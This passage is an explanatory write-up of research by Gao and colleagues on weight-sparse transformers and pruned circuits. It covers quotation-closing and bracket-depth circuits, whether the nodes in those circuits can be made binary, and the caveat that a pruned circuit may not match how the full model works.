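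The models had 7.4 million to 475 million weights, of which 0.9 million to 14.8 million were nonzero. Models tended to lose less when they had more total weights for a given number of nonzero weights, or more nonzero weights for a given total. The second trend conflicts with the main purpose of the method, which is to make circuits smaller by using fewer nonzero weights. Larger circuits may lose less because they spread information over more nodes, so each node needs less precision. Gao and colleagues describe the results as very noisy, so both trends are tentative.

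The published figures are averages over all the tasks, so results for individual tasks may differ widely. If 16 tasks stayed at 0.15 and the other four did no better than guessing, the average would be 0.26. This would fit the researchers' statement that they can often, but by no means always, make a task's nodes binary.

### Closing a quotation and counting brackets

Two of the circuits suggest why tasks would differ. In the first task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes, including two neurons in the first MLP layer. One neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's activation as a key to find the opening mark and the second's as the value to copy. The model then predicts the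 matching mark.

Two values should be enough for each neuron. The first only has to separate quotation marks from other tokens. The second needs one value for double marks and one for single marks. Its value on other tokens hardly matters, because the attention head ignores them. A GELU neuron's output can't fall below −0.17, so if the value for single marks is lower than that, it must belong to the residual-stream coordinate the neuron writes to, not the neuron. Gao and colleagues describe the values for double and single marks both as the neuron's output and as that coordinate's values.

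In the second task, the model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. The circuit works in three steps:

- In layer 2, one coordinate of an attention head's values is active on each opening bracket.
- The head averages this value over all the tokens so far and writes the result to the residual stream as a measure of depth.
- In layer 4, another attention head compares the depth with a fixed level. It writes a signal for two closing brackets only if the depth is clearly above that level.

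None of the values in these steps is an MLP neuron. The bracket detector and the final signal could both be binary, but the nesting depth computed between them is a matter of degree. Gao and colleagues report that one node in this circuit takes three meaningful values, for text outside a list, in a simple list and in a nested list. A step function has to merge two of them. It could still separate nested lists from the rest, but in the original circuit the second attention head does that.

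Because the depth is an average, it also depends on the length of the text. If the detector outputs 1 on an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 20 give 0.1, the same as one among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close only one bracket after a long nested list, and it did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment made the model close two brackets after a simple list. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that they too store depth in the size of a value.

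Some attention keys grow steadily through a text so that the model pays more attention to recent tokens, and two values could mark only one boundary between earlier and later tokens. Since the experiment made every node in a circuit binary, the circuit could fail at a task because of an attention key even if two values were enough for all its MLP neurons. Repeating the experiment with only the MLP neurons replaced would test the binarisation claim for neurons.

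### Pruned circuits may differ from the full model

A node may also behave differently in the pruned circuit than in the full model. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* repeats the pruning on sparse models trained on simple stories. In one circuit, a node was negative for questions and close to zero for other sentences, so it looked like a two-valued question detector. In the full model, the node's value at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question.

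Pruning also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, although there was no reason for the model to have learned this rule. The circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" needed about 10 nodes. These experiments fixed the removed nodes at zero rather than at their means, which made the circuits smaller and possibly less faithful. The problem of finding circuits for rules the model hasn't learned may therefore be milder in the work of Gao and colleagues.

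A pruned circuit can work with two-valued nodes even if the full model uses more than two values. Gao and colleagues describe a stricter standard, under which replacing a node's "on" value with any other "on" value from real text should leave performance unchanged. They report that their models meet this standard for only some tasks.
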